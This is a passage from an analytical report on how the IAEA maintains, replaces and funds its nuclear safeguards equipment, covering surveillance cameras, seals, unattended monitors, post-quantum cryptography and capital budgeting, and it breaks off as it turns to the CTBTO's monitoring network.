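The IAEA began planning to replace the DCM-14 in 2003, only five years after approving it, which turned out not to be too early. Most of the dates below come from ISPO's *Liaisons* (2009), a newsletter from the office that manages American support for safeguards, and from the IAEA's *D&IS Programme 2012–2013*, a plan of its development work.

| Date | Step |
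|---|---|
| 2003 | The IAEA starts the project and collects requirements from inspectors, technicians and outside experts |
| Late 2004 | A German–American partnership wins the contract |
| April 2006 | Conceptual design finished |
| March 2007 | Detailed design finished |
| September 2008 | Prototypes reach the IAEA, which accepts them |
| June 2011 | The IAEA accepts the finished camera |
| 2011 | Outside experts complete a vulnerability assessment; field tests begin |
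| 2012 | Routine use starts, with full authorization due by the end of the year |

In 2009 the developers still expected final acceptance in July 2010. Some work was already six months behind because the contractor had lost key staff, the software had unexpected problems and the IAEA was late to specify how the camera should encrypt its data. The whole process took about twice as long as developing the MIVS or the DCM-14.

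National support programmes did much of this work. The IAEA has no dedicated budget for research and development, according to its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020). Instead, it sends out task proposals, and each national programme decides whether to accept them. There are 24 such programmes, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*. Germany and the United States supported the camera's development, and the European Commission's programme took on the vulnerability assessment. Germany later agreed to support the camera throughout its life, including firmware updates. The arrangement gives the IAEA equipment that it could not develop from its own budget, but a donor's change of priorities could leave a camera without technical support.

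States and plant operators have to accept the equipment too. Other inspectorates, such as Euratom in the European Union, often share cameras with the IAEA, so the IAEA agreed procedures that let each party review the images independently. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014) describes the difficulty of fitting new cameras to outdated infrastructure inside plants. The IAEA reused that infrastructure where it could to save money. For plants under construction, it worked with operators and regulators on surveillance needs for the next half century. If each generation of cameras lasts 15 to 20 years, such a plant will need about three generations over that period, most of which nobody has designed yet.

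### How an NGSS camera works

In a DCM-14 system, the analogue camera, the digital module and the cable between them all needed protection, because anyone who could reach the cable might feed in a false picture. An NGSS camera has its image sensor on the same circuit board as the processing electronics, so the picture is digital from the start and the parts that matter for security sit together in a small, electronically sealed core that reveals tampering. The core authenticates each image cryptographically and encrypts it so that outsiders cannot view it. The IAEA describes three layers of this protection, which will need updating as cryptography ages.

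The camera stores its images on solid-state memory and can pass them to a central unit in the plant, which sends them to the IAEA if the state allows. Batteries keep the camera running for long periods when the plant's power fails. For comparison, the backup supply on one of the DCM-14 server systems lasted about 48 hours.

Several of these features were meant to reduce lifetime cost. Technicians can swap out faulty modules, and people from outside the IAEA can replace some parts without casting doubt on the images, because the sealed core remains intact. Solid-state memory removed the need to replace tape recorders every two years. One camera with a fisheye lens can record four views, so it can replace several older cameras. The developers also used standard commercial components where possible and planned from the start for 15 to 20 years of field use.

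How much the IAEA has saved is unclear. Martin Moeslinger, who oversaw the project, told an IAEA event in 2015 that the design would reduce the total cost of ownership, but gave no price. Some costs have moved to image review. The camera can take a colour picture every second, so inspectors have far more to review, and the IAEA has had to develop new software to help them. The camera also depends on commercial components, which exposes it to market changes like those that ended the use of film. In its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022), the IAEA planned to hold larger stocks of lithium-ion batteries and solid-state memory because of disrupted supply. Radiation was still a problem more than 20 years after the Fraunhofer test, and support programmes were making about 250 neutron shields for the cameras' memory cards.

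### Running two generations side by side

The IAEA planned to switch gradually from DCM-14 cameras to the NGSS, because technicians can reach some cameras only when a reactor shuts down and the agency wanted a reasonable return on cameras it had bought recently. In 2009 the developers expected DCM-14 cameras to stay in the field for up to seven years after the official release of the NGSS. They designed the new central unit to accept the old cameras too, so that technicians could replace the server and a few cameras on one visit and leave the others for later.

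In October 2014, the IAEA still had more than 1,200 older cameras to replace within four to five years, or roughly 240 to 300 a year. In 2015 it expected to finish by 2019, seven years after routine use of the new cameras began and in line with the original estimate. Replacing legacy equipment was still an objective in its plan for 2022–2023, so some old cameras may have remained in use after 2019.

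By then the IAEA was already working on requirements for the next system, which is due to replace the NGSS after 2028. If moving from requirements to routine use again takes nine years, the successor will enter routine use in about 2031, when the first NGSS cameras will be 19 years old. A second seven-year changeover would then last until about 2038. This schedule only just fits the 15-to-20-year design life and leaves little room for another delay like the one in 2009–2011.

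### What happens when inspectors cannot reach the cameras

All of these schedules depend on technicians being able to reach the equipment. During the Covid-19 pandemic they often could not, or had to spend weeks in quarantine first, and the IAEA expected the resulting backlog of maintenance on non-critical equipment to strain its staff throughout 2022. In Iran, the IAEA has lost access because of government decisions, a problem that maintenance funding cannot solve.

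From February 2021 Iran let the cameras the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal go on recording, but kept the recordings. In June an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran then removed all four. In September Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors would repair the agency's cameras in Iran within days (Iran International, *Director General of the Agency*, 2021). Iran let the inspectors service equipment elsewhere, but not at Karaj.

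On 15 December 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials could examine a sample camera with inspectors present, and that the IAEA would install replacements before the end of the month (IAEA 2021). The IAEA did so, after a gap of about six months, but Iran still kept the recordings.

In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment after the IAEA's Board of Governors criticized its lack of cooperation. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left the country. They later returned to some sites that had not been bombed, including the Bushehr power plant, but in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still had no access to the bombed enrichment sites and could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

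Only part of this loss was technical. The attack at Karaj destroyed a camera, and its storage unit went missing. Cameras can also run out of storage. The memory card in one type of DCM-14 camera held up to 150,000 images, enough for about 17 months at one image every five minutes but only 104 days at one a minute. Once the card is full or the battery is flat, the camera stops recording until it is serviced. A bigger card or a longer-lasting battery keeps the camera recording for longer when inspectors are late.

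Better engineering would have made little difference to the rest. The IAEA had replacement cameras for Karaj but lacked permission to install them. The 27 cameras that Iran removed in 2022 had not worn out, and there will never be footage of what happened at those locations while the cameras were gone. Iran could still hand over the recordings it has withheld intact. At the bombed sites, it is hard to tell how much monitoring was lost to damage and how much to Iran's refusal of access, because the IAEA would need to enter the sites to find out which of its equipment survived.

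A gap in the record also creates work that no equipment budget covers. The IAEA warned in 1977 that when a camera fails and has no duplicate, inspectors may have to re-establish the inventory by checking the material itself, which is slow and very expensive. Inspectors can do this for fuel in a storage pond, but it is much harder for centrifuge parts that left a workshop during the months without cameras, because inspectors do not know how many there were or where they went.

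## Seals and unattended instruments, 2000 to 2026

The IAEA needs far more seals than cameras because a seal covers only a single lid, hatch or cabinet door, while a camera covers a whole room. The American Nuclear Society has published figures of 24,800 installed seals and 1,563 cameras. According to the IAEA, inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021. At five minutes each, that would take more than 2,300 hours, so the time a seal takes can matter more than its price.

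A seal lets an inspector detect that a container has been opened, but it cannot prevent the opening. The inspector has to establish that the loop through the lid is intact and that the seal is the original, not a copy.

### The metal cap seal

The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the procedure. An inspector passes a multistranded wire around the item and through the seal, then snaps a double copper cap onto the base. The cap and base have unique markings on their inner surfaces. On a later visit the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff check the markings. Each seal therefore works only once, and the IAEA cannot be certain that it was genuine until it reaches headquarters.

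The material in a metal seal costs perhaps a dollar, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which also reports that about two staff members examine the returned seals. The IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals (those without a power source) in 2021. If two people examined them all, each seal would have received about 11 minutes of one person's time. Assuming each employee costs €150,000 a year, the examination would cost about €18 a seal, many times the cost of the material.

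The design also becomes less secure as it ages, even though each seal is new, because an adversary has more time to find a way of opening it unnoticed and to use that method elsewhere.

### Passive seals that inspectors can check on site

The Cobra seal avoids the trip to Vienna by using a loop of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the rest makes a unique pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a new photograph at the next visit. The seal needs no power, but its reader is an electronic instrument. The tender website Stotles lists a €135,000 contract under which Euratom could buy up to ten readers for the latest version, the iCobra, together with software. If Euratom bought all ten, each reader cost at most €13,500.

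The IAEA began looking for a successor to the metal seal more than forty years after introducing it. In its call for ideas, it asked whether an inspector could authenticate a seal in the field without breaking it. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the need to balance cost, security and ease of use, satisfy other inspectorates that would share the seal, and replace a seal that had become part of the IAEA's working culture.

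The field verifiable passive seal (FVPS) is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. It needs no tools, battery or maintenance. When inspectors attach one, they take three reference photographs with a reader that has a special lens, a light and its own software. At the next visit they take new photographs, and the comparison shows at once whether anyone has tampered with the seal. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, which staff used to track by hand.

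The IAEA planned to expand use of the FVPS from 2023, and in mid-2025 it was still gradually replacing the metal seal with it. During the changeover, the agency has to maintain both the Vienna examination service and the new readers. In the longer run, much of the upkeep will move from the seals to the readers. The etched aluminium could last for decades, but the camera and software that check it will need replacing several times in that period, and each new reader must still work with the old reference photographs.

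### Electronic seals

An electronic seal sends pulses of light round a loop of optical fibre. If someone opens the loop, the light stops returning. The seal records when the loop opens and closes, so a plant operator can open a door for legitimate work without an inspector present, and the inspector can later compare the seal's log with the operator's account. The seal is reusable but expensive, and its battery needs replacing before it runs out. Around 2006 the IAEA used about 2,000 active seals, which need power, compared with 30,000 passive ones a year.

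Its standard electronic model has been the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). In a 2016 study for the US and German governments' joint safeguards work, Smartt, Brotz and colleagues examined the problems of using EOSS throughout the life of a German reactor, including shutdown, spent fuel removal and decommissioning. Spent fuel can stay in storage for decades after a reactor closes, which is far longer than any battery lasts and probably longer than the electronics last.

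The IAEA has since begun replacing the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). By mid-2025 it had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four states, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version. The IAEA gave no reason when it reported the change, but "asymmetric" refers to a form of cryptography, so data security may have been one reason.

### What it costs to seal one container for a year

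The table compares the three types on a single container. The figures are invented, except for the price of the metal seal and the estimate for examining it. Inspectors' time costs €2 a minute.

| Seal | Fixed cost per year | Cost of each check | 1 check a year | 4 checks | 12 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | None | €39 (new seal €1, 10 minutes €20, examination €18) | €39 | €156 | €468 |
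| Field-verifiable passive | €15 (seal and fitting spread over 5 years, share of a reader) | €10 (5 minutes) | €25 | €55 | €135 |
| Electronic | €250 (seal spread over 10 years, new battery every 2) | €4 (2 minutes) | €254 | €266 | €298 |

On these assumptions, the seal with the lowest purchase price is never the cheapest to use. The electronic seal costs less than the metal seal at eight or more checks a year, but it would need 40 checks a year to cost less than the field-verifiable seal.

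The comparison changes if the operator needs to open the container, because opening it uses up a passive seal and an inspector normally has to come and attach another. If a special trip costs €2,500, avoiding one would cover the electronic seal's fixed costs for ten years. Electronic seals therefore make most sense on doors and hatches that open often, and passive seals on casks that will stay shut.

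The work can take longer than ten minutes at some sites, because inspectors may have to climb to the top of a cask or work in high radiation. For this reason, the IAEA has also looked for ways to avoid sealing casks one by one. One alternative is a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a storage area. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed it at five facilities in four states, and engineers were already designing a third version with all-new hardware and software. The curtain spares inspectors a lot of climbing, but it replaces seals that need little upkeep with electronics that need regular renewal.

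Labour would be a bigger problem at a repository for spent fuel. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned site, where casks would arrive roughly every day for several decades. Sending inspectors to attach, verify and remove every seal would put a heavy burden on the IAEA, so the study looks at letting the operator do it. The seal would then have to remain trustworthy even when handled by the party under inspection.

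### The parts of an unattended monitoring system

A seal shows whether somebody opened something. To measure how much material passes through a pipe, the IAEA uses unattended monitoring systems, whose parts age at very different rates. The lifespans below are rough figures for industrial equipment in general, not the IAEA's own.

| Part | What it does | Usual reason for replacement | Rough life |
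|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Responds to neutrons or gamma rays | Radiation damage, unobtainable parts | 15 to 30 years |
| Signal electronics | Turn the detector's pulses into counts | Discontinued chips, loss of expert support | 10 to 15 years |
| Computer | Collects and stores the data | Wear, end of the maker's support | About 5 years |
| Software | Runs the system and helps inspectors review the data | Security flaws, new operating systems | Needs regular updates |
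| Backup batteries | Keep the system running in a power cut | Loss of capacity | 3 to 5 years |

Some instruments depend on specialized materials with no steady supply. The IAEA checks fresh fuel with a portable instrument that exposes the fuel to neutrons from an americium-lithium source. Nobody makes these sources any more, and existing ones of the required strength are very hard to ship across borders. The IAEA bought an electrical neutron generator instead in 2019, received it in 2021 and then needed outside expertise to integrate it with the instrument.

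The IAEA relies on continuous support for some signal electronics from their developers, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and the company BOT Engineering. Software can need similar support even when the instrument hasn't changed. The IAEA's enrichment monitor, which measures uranium gas as it flows through a pipe, depends on three programs. In its 2022–2023 plan, the IAEA said it would obtain the programs' latest source code and pay an outside organization for stable versions that met current standards.

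The same plan also described the existing method of detecting tampering with the cabinets around the electronics as obsolete and its replacement as urgent. Hundreds of these cabinets hold secure components. Even if the electronics inside still work, the IAEA would have trouble showing that nobody had interfered with them. It was considering small radar sensors that would detect someone reaching into a cabinet. To protect cables, it was developing a device that sends a pulse down the line and detects reflections from a cut or splice. It hoped to have the device in field tests by mid-2023, but performance tests were still under way in mid-2025.

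The IAEA is trying to reduce these costs by using more standard modules and commercial parts. One planned device would sign the data and handle the secure connection to Vienna, so some sites would no longer need a local computer, one of the shortest-lived parts of the system.

The IAEA's 99.9% availability for its field systems counts failures per use, so it is not comparable with the CTBTO's data availability. An outage of an afternoon and one of four months would each count as one failure. The figure shows that failures are rare, which is impressive for equipment that often runs for months without a visit, but it doesn't measure how much data the IAEA lost.

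### Two fuel plants in Japan

Renovating a monitoring system can be slow even when the detectors stay in place. In 2022 the IAEA planned new software for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is designed to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The software would compare instrument readings with the operator's declarations and notify the operator within 2 to 48 hours whether to proceed with a step or hold it. Engineers have to design each version for a particular plant. Before writing the algorithm, they study the plant's measurement points, trace the flow of material, and map the exchanges between operator and inspectors.

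The IAEA built its first such system in 2020, for a facility at Chornobyl in Ukraine, and expected the Rokkasho version by early 2023. In mid-2025 it was still developing one for two unnamed Japanese facilities. If Rokkasho is one of them, the project was more than two years late, even though it did not require replacing any detectors.

Some of the monitoring equipment for J-MOX, the Japanese plant for mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, was ready too early. By mid-2025 manufacturers had built four measurement systems for its glove boxes (sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium), and the IAEA had tested them and prepared them for shipping. But Japan did not expect to complete the main process building until March 2028. A computer with a five-year life would be more than halfway through it by then. Buying the detectors early and the computers late would avoid some of this waste, although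 engineers still need computers to test the whole system.

### Whether sending data to Vienna saves money

Eliminating visits that inspectors make only to copy data from a computer is an obvious way to save money. Nuclear Engineering International described a trial at the Mochovce power plant in Slovakia that sent electronic seal data and pictures at five-minute intervals to Vienna by satellite each day. By 2022 the IAEA was receiving data remotely from 148 facilities in 33 states.

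Remote transmission reduces inspectors' travel and lets technicians in Vienna see when a device is deteriorating, diagnose the fault and bring the right part on the first visit. The IAEA also uses the connections to check its inventory of installed equipment. Data continued to arrive during the Covid-19 pandemic.

But the network needs its own upkeep, which has been growing. The volume of data doubled in three years to about one terabyte a month in 2021, while the number of facilities grew by only about 5% a year, so most of the increase came from each facility sending more data, partly because newer cameras produce larger files. Maintenance work and network costs rose too. Upkeep also includes checking the network's security at least every two years and replacing the devices that encrypt its connections as they become obsolete. By 2022, information technology had replaced inspection equipment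 as the largest item in the safeguards department's budget after staff.

The IAEA's requests to donors give a rough idea of the central cost. In its 2022–2023 plan, it sought about €120,000 a year for software work, €100,000 for a security check and up to €200,000 for servers, storage and network equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and the security check is repeated every two years, this comes to €210,000 a year, or about €1,400 per facility. The true cost is higher because this sum excludes IAEA staff, the connections and whatever the regular budget pays for.

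If the connection and local upkeep cost another €6,000 a year, the total is €7,400. At €2,500 a trip, as in the electronic seal example, the link pays for itself if it saves three trips a year. A plant that would otherwise need monthly data collection would easily save that many. A reactor where inspectors must come anyway to count fuel may not, because remote transmission shortens their visits without removing the travel.

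The claim that remote transmission saves money is therefore believable for busy or distant sites, but not for every site. The IAEA's 2022–2023 plan describes large savings in inspectors' effort but gives no figure. The savings and the costs may also fall on different budgets. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists wider use of remote transmission as a priority, and explains that the regular budget pays for inspections while improvements to the technology depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. If a donor stopped paying for the network, the regular budget could have to cover more travel.

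### When a working device is no longer trusted

Signatures that outsiders can check but not forge require asymmetric cryptography. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and others check the signature with a public key. With symmetric cryptography, everyone shares one secret key, so anyone who can check the data can also forge them, which is awkward when several inspectorates share a device.

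A device can lose this protection without any physical fault. If someone extracts its private key, the IAEA can no longer rely on the device's signatures until it installs a new key under secure conditions. If mathematicians or a powerful enough computer break the algorithm, new keys for the same algorithm don't help. A forger could also backdate a false record and give it a valid signature, so the IAEA would have to re-sign its archive with a stronger algorithm before the old one failed. The IAEA cannot protect encrypted pictures that an outsider has already copied, because the outsider can keep them until decryption becomes possible.

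A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the asymmetric schemes now in common use. In a November 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the US standards agency NIST proposed to discourage their most common security strengths after 2030 and to prohibit the schemes entirely after 2035. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organizations to plan the change by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Neither timetable binds the IAEA, but national laboratories develop much of its equipment and governments have to accept the data.

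An instrument installed in 2026 with a 15-year life would run until 2041, six years past the final deadline of 2035, and even one installed in 2021 would run a year past it. Such instruments can stay in service only if they can run new algorithms. NIST's main new signature standard, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A computer in a cabinet can handle that, but a small battery-powered seal that signs every entry in its log may have too little memory, and sending the extra data would drain its battery faster.

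Quantum-resistant algorithms can fail too. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, a scheme for exchanging secret keys, among its candidates for standardization. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), whose attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. ML-DSA relies on different mathematical problems, which involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), but its security also depends on nobody finding a much better attack.

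Switching to ML-DSA once may therefore not be enough for an instrument meant to last 15 years. Its designers should assume that the algorithm will change again and leave enough memory, processing power and battery capacity for a replacement. The NIST standard SLH-DSA is a possible alternative because it does not depend on lattices, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long. Designers also need a secure way to install the new algorithm, since an attacker could use a weak update process to take over the device. The field verifiable passive seal avoids most of these problems because it has no electronics, although its readers and the database of reference photographs still need protection.

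Replacing equipment that cannot change its algorithm would be expensive mainly because the agency would have to pay for it all at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 instruments, each with a €10,000 security module that lasts 15 years, replacing the modules steadily would cost about €670,000 a year. If the algorithm failed and none of the modules could run a new one, the agency would need €10 million immediately, even if it had staggered their purchase. If each module were a separate unit that technicians could swap without disturbing the detector, the agency could keep the detector, the most durable part of the instrument, but would still have to pay the €10 million.

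## How the IAEA sets money aside for replacement, 2009 to 2026

The IAEA expects to spend €18.8 million of its 2026 operating budget on equipment and software, which is 4% of the total, compared with 74% for staff (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). A sudden bill of €10 million, as in the last example, would be more than half of the amount for equipment and software.

### Why yearly budgets suit replacement badly

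The IAEA plans its work two years at a time, but its member states approve its budget every year at the General Conference. Two-year budgets would require an amendment to the IAEA's statute. By July 2023, 61 of the 178 members had accepted the amendment, short of the required two thirds, or 119.

Equipment purchases don't fit this calendar. The IAEA's neutron generator, for example, took two years to arrive. Replacement costs also vary widely from year to year. The IAEA expects to need €5.4 million for major safeguards equipment in 2027 but €18.8 million in 2034, as much as the whole agency's 2026 operating budget allows for equipment and software. If it asked for that whole sum in 2034, member states would have to accept a jump in their dues or the IAEA would have to delay the purchases. Delay is tempting because old equipment usually lasts another year and a government that refuses the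 money sees no immediate harm.

### A fund that can carry money over

Since 2009 the IAEA has had a reserve, the Major Capital Investment Fund, to avoid repeatedly postponing investments or suddenly raising dues. The fund may pay only for major infrastructure listed in the Major Capital Investment Plan, such as monitoring equipment, computer systems, laboratories and buildings. The plan is a ten-year list of projects that the IAEA updates every year.

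*The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) describes several ways money can enter the fund. Member states pay a capital portion on top of the operating budget, and this whole portion goes into the fund. The IAEA also transfers whatever remains unspent from earlier operating budgets, and its Board of Governors can approve other sources. Money can stay in the fund from one year to the next, and for 2025 the IAEA planned to pay for €2.1 million of projects with money carried over from earlier years.

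The director general proposes the projects, and the Board reviews them with the rest of the budget. The General Conference then votes on the capital portion separately, so that the IAEA cannot spend it on day-to-day operations.

These rules would solve the problem of yearly budgets if the fund were large enough to build up a balance. The hypothetical station in the first section had $675,000 in reserve before its largest bill, whereas the IAEA assigned all €6.0 million of the fund's new money for 2026 to projects in that same year.

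Unspent balances are also an unreliable source, because an agency short of money has little left over. In a statement on the IAEA's accounts, the EU (2026) commended the agency for using 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, which would leave less than €1 million. The IAEA planned to use no leftover money for its 2026 projects, and the fund's yearly allocation fell from €8.4 million to €6.0 million. The agency also cut the capital portion of members' dues by about €279,000 and raised the management and administration budget by the same amount.

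### What the IAEA planned and what it could pay for

The table compares the IAEA's plans with the money it assigned from the fund, in millions of euros. The figures for 2027 are preliminary.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards operating budget | 167.7 | 171.4 | 171.4 | 171.4 |
| Replacing major safeguards equipment: planned | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Replacing major safeguards equipment: from the fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
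| All safeguards capital projects: planned | 8.6 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| All safeguards capital projects: from the fund | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agency-wide information systems: planned | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| Agency-wide information systems: from the fund | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole capital plan | 37.6 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.4 |
| Whole capital plan: from the fund | 8.2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

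The IAEA's project to replace major safeguards equipment covers surveillance systems, handheld radiation detectors, laboratory mass spectrometers, data centres and verification software. It needs €25.9 million over the four years and receives nothing from the fund. All of the fund's money for safeguards, €4.1 million out of a planned €37.5 million, goes to equipment to monitor J-MOX, the new Japanese fuel plant.

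The fund covers some other projects in full. In 2026 it pays the IAEA's entire €1.7 million share of major repairs to the buildings the agency occupies in Vienna, a cost split with Austria and other organizations. It also pays the full €0.6 million for software that manages technical cooperation, the IAEA's aid to members in using nuclear technology. Without one part of that project, the IAEA would have to find another €0.8 million a year for software licences after 2027. It makes sense to put guaranteed money into shared obligations and projects that prevent higher running costs, especially if donors are more willing to pay for radiation detectors than for building repairs, but this leaves the replacement of safeguards equipment dependent on those donors.

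The gap in the table shows how far guaranteed money falls short of the plan, but the IAEA may buy more than that money covers. It hopes voluntary contributions will cover the rest, and it may get some of the equipment that way. The operating budget also includes about €25 million a year for providing and developing safeguards instruments, which may cover smaller replacements.

However, the operating budget is losing value. The IAEA proposed a rise of 3.8% in 2026 and another 3.8% in 2027 to cover higher prices. Member states instead agreed on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same sum of money, so it buys less as prices rise. According to the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, the draft budget for 2027 left out the increase again. With both increases, the safeguards budget would have reached about €184.7 million in 2027. Without them, it is almost €20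 million lower over the two years combined, which is more than the €13.8 million the IAEA needs to replace major safeguards equipment in the same period.

### A peak that moved two years later

The ten-year plan should give governments early warning of large bills, but the IAEA's forecast of the cost of replacing major safeguards equipment changed a lot between July 2024 and July 2025. This table shows the change in millions of euros.

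| Forecast made in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 6.0 | – | – |
| 2025 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 13.9 |

The expected cost for 2026 to 2033 fell from €87.1 million to €60.5 million, and the most expensive year moved from 2032 to 2034. The IAEA used the same price level for both forecasts, so the change isn't due to prices.

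The IAEA may have found that some equipment will last longer than it assumed, which would be a real saving. It may also have postponed replacements because it did not expect to have the money, in which case the equipment will be older and less reliable by the time it is replaced. The IAEA is less likely to have moved items to another budget, because this project's share of all forecast replacement costs rose from about 40% to about 52%.

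The forecast cost of replacements for 2026 almost doubled, from €4.4 million to €8.4 million, after a year in which the fund paid for none of the €6.2 million due. This near-term increase is more consistent with postponed replacements than with equipment lasting longer. The most urgent needs for 2026 and 2027 include portable gamma-ray detectors and a mass spectrometer, which measures the isotopes in nuclear samples.

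The IAEA's ten-year cost estimate has been fairly steady, at €97.1 million for the ten years from 2024 and €93.2 million for the ten years from 2026. Setting aside about €9.3 million a year would cover the later estimate, provided the IAEA could save money in the cheaper years. That is more than the fund's yearly income of €6.0 million. The whole capital plan would need almost €37 million a year.

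### What depreciation can show about ageing

Another way to check whether an agency is renewing its equipment is to compare its yearly purchases with its depreciation. Depreciation is the price of each device spread over its assumed service life. An agency with €100 million of equipment and a ten-year service life would record €10 million of depreciation a year. If it bought only €7 million of new equipment each year, its stock would probably be ageing.

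This test tends to make renewal look better than it is. Depreciation is based on the original price, but a replacement is bought at today's price. If prices rose by 3.8% a year, a device bought for €100,000 would cost about €145,000 to replace ten years later, so an agency whose purchases only matched depreciation would spend too little to replace its devices. A device that has passed its assumed life also adds nothing to depreciation, even if inspectors still use it. An agency with many such devices would record little depreciation, so even modest purchases would look sufficient.

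Purchases can also mislead as a measure of replacement, because they include new equipment that doesn't replace anything, such as the detectors for J-MOX. A camera's book value doesn't show whether anyone still makes its parts or whether its cryptography is secure. The IAEA's auditor gave an unqualified opinion on the 2025 accounts, which means that they present the agency's finances fairly, but the opinion doesn't cover the condition of its equipment. The ten-year plan is more useful for judging future replacement needs because it starts from the equipment that needs replacing and uses current prices.

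### Relying on donations

The IAEA estimates that safeguards will need €223.7 million in 2026, including capital projects. Members' dues cover €172.4 million of this. The IAEA has to seek the other €51.3 million (23%) from voluntary contributions, and €11.1 million of that is for capital projects.

Donations let a single government pay for a device without waiting for 180 member states to agree on a budget. National support programmes also provide expertise that would be expensive for the IAEA to employ permanently, as the German and US programmes did for the current surveillance camera.

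Donations also avoid a political dispute. The G-77 and China want the regular budget to reflect the equal importance of safeguards, nuclear safety and the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology. An increase for safeguards could therefore lead to demands for increases elsewhere, while a donation for cameras leaves member states' dues unchanged. But the group is wary of fundraising that might draw money away from technical cooperation, and it noted that the unfunded part of the proposed 2027 budget had grown.

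The main argument against relying on donations is that they are optional, while safeguards are a legal obligation. Commenting on the 2027 draft budget, the EU (2026) said that the IAEA must have the resources to meet its obligations and will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grows. The EU still supported another year of zero nominal growth for the sake of consensus, but warned that repeated real cuts would eventually affect the IAEA's work.

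Donated equipment also brings costs that the donor may not cover. If a government gave the IAEA a €1 million instrument that lasted ten years and cost €50,000 a year to maintain, the IAEA would have to spend €500,000 on maintenance and then pay for a replacement. If the donor also covered the ten years of maintenance, the gift would cost €1.5 million, but the regular budget would bear no extra cost until the instrument needed replacing. Germany's lifetime support for the current camera is a step towards this kind of donation.

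The IAEA's research laboratories near Vienna are a larger example, although they work on subjects such as food and health, not safeguards. Their renovation began in 2014 with an initial budget of €31 million, two thirds of it from outside the regular budget. In its 2025 budget, the IAEA planned almost nothing for replacing equipment in these laboratories in 2025 and €5.6 million in 2026. It now expects to need €61.7 million for its research laboratories between 2026 and 2035, about twice the initial renovation budget. The fund covers €1.2 million of the €11.1 million due in the first two years. Donors did not provide all of this equipment, but their help with the renovation came without a secure source of money for later replacements.

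### When members pay late

The IAEA depends on member states to pay their share of the approved budget, and in 2023 late payments caused the worst cash shortage it had experienced. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* that Grossi, the director general, told the Board he did not know whether he could pay salaries a month later. Members responded, and the IAEA's finances were sound throughout 2024.

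The problem soon returned, and in May 2026 the EU expressed strong concern that members still owed €124.2 million. That is nearly a third of the total dues for 2025 and more than three months of spending under the regular budget. The IAEA's Working Capital Fund, which covers spending until dues arrive, holds €15.2 million, enough for less than two weeks. The IAEA has proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would help with short delays but cover less than a third of the €124.2 million.

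By June, Grossi was warning that the IAEA could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The EU (2026) told the Board that more than half of the agency's members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their 2026 dues.

A cash shortage is likely to affect equipment early, because the IAEA can postpone a purchase much more easily than a salary. The investment fund's money comes from the capital portion of members' dues, so it arrives late when members pay late. An unspent balance is little help if it consists of unpaid dues. Managers may also hesitate to order an instrument that takes two years to arrive if they don't know whether the agency will have cash in two months.

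## How the CTBTO worked out what its ageing network needs, 2023 to 2025

The IAEA forecasts its replacement costs ten years ahead. The CTBTO has made a forecast for the 20 years from 2026 and has explained its method in more detail. The work began with a paper in February 2023 that proposed dealing with the needs of 2024–2025 first and longer-term needs afterwards. A paper on the technical approach followed in February 2024, and one on long-term requirements that August. Two more, in September 2024 and January 2025, covered financial scenarios and their risks. These five papers total 227 pages, according to Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco in *Building the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy through international expert consultation*. By August 2025 there were seven papers. At the request of Working Group B, the CTBTO had also made an initial estimate for the auxiliary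 seismic stations, which their host countries are responsible for maintaining.

### How long each part should last

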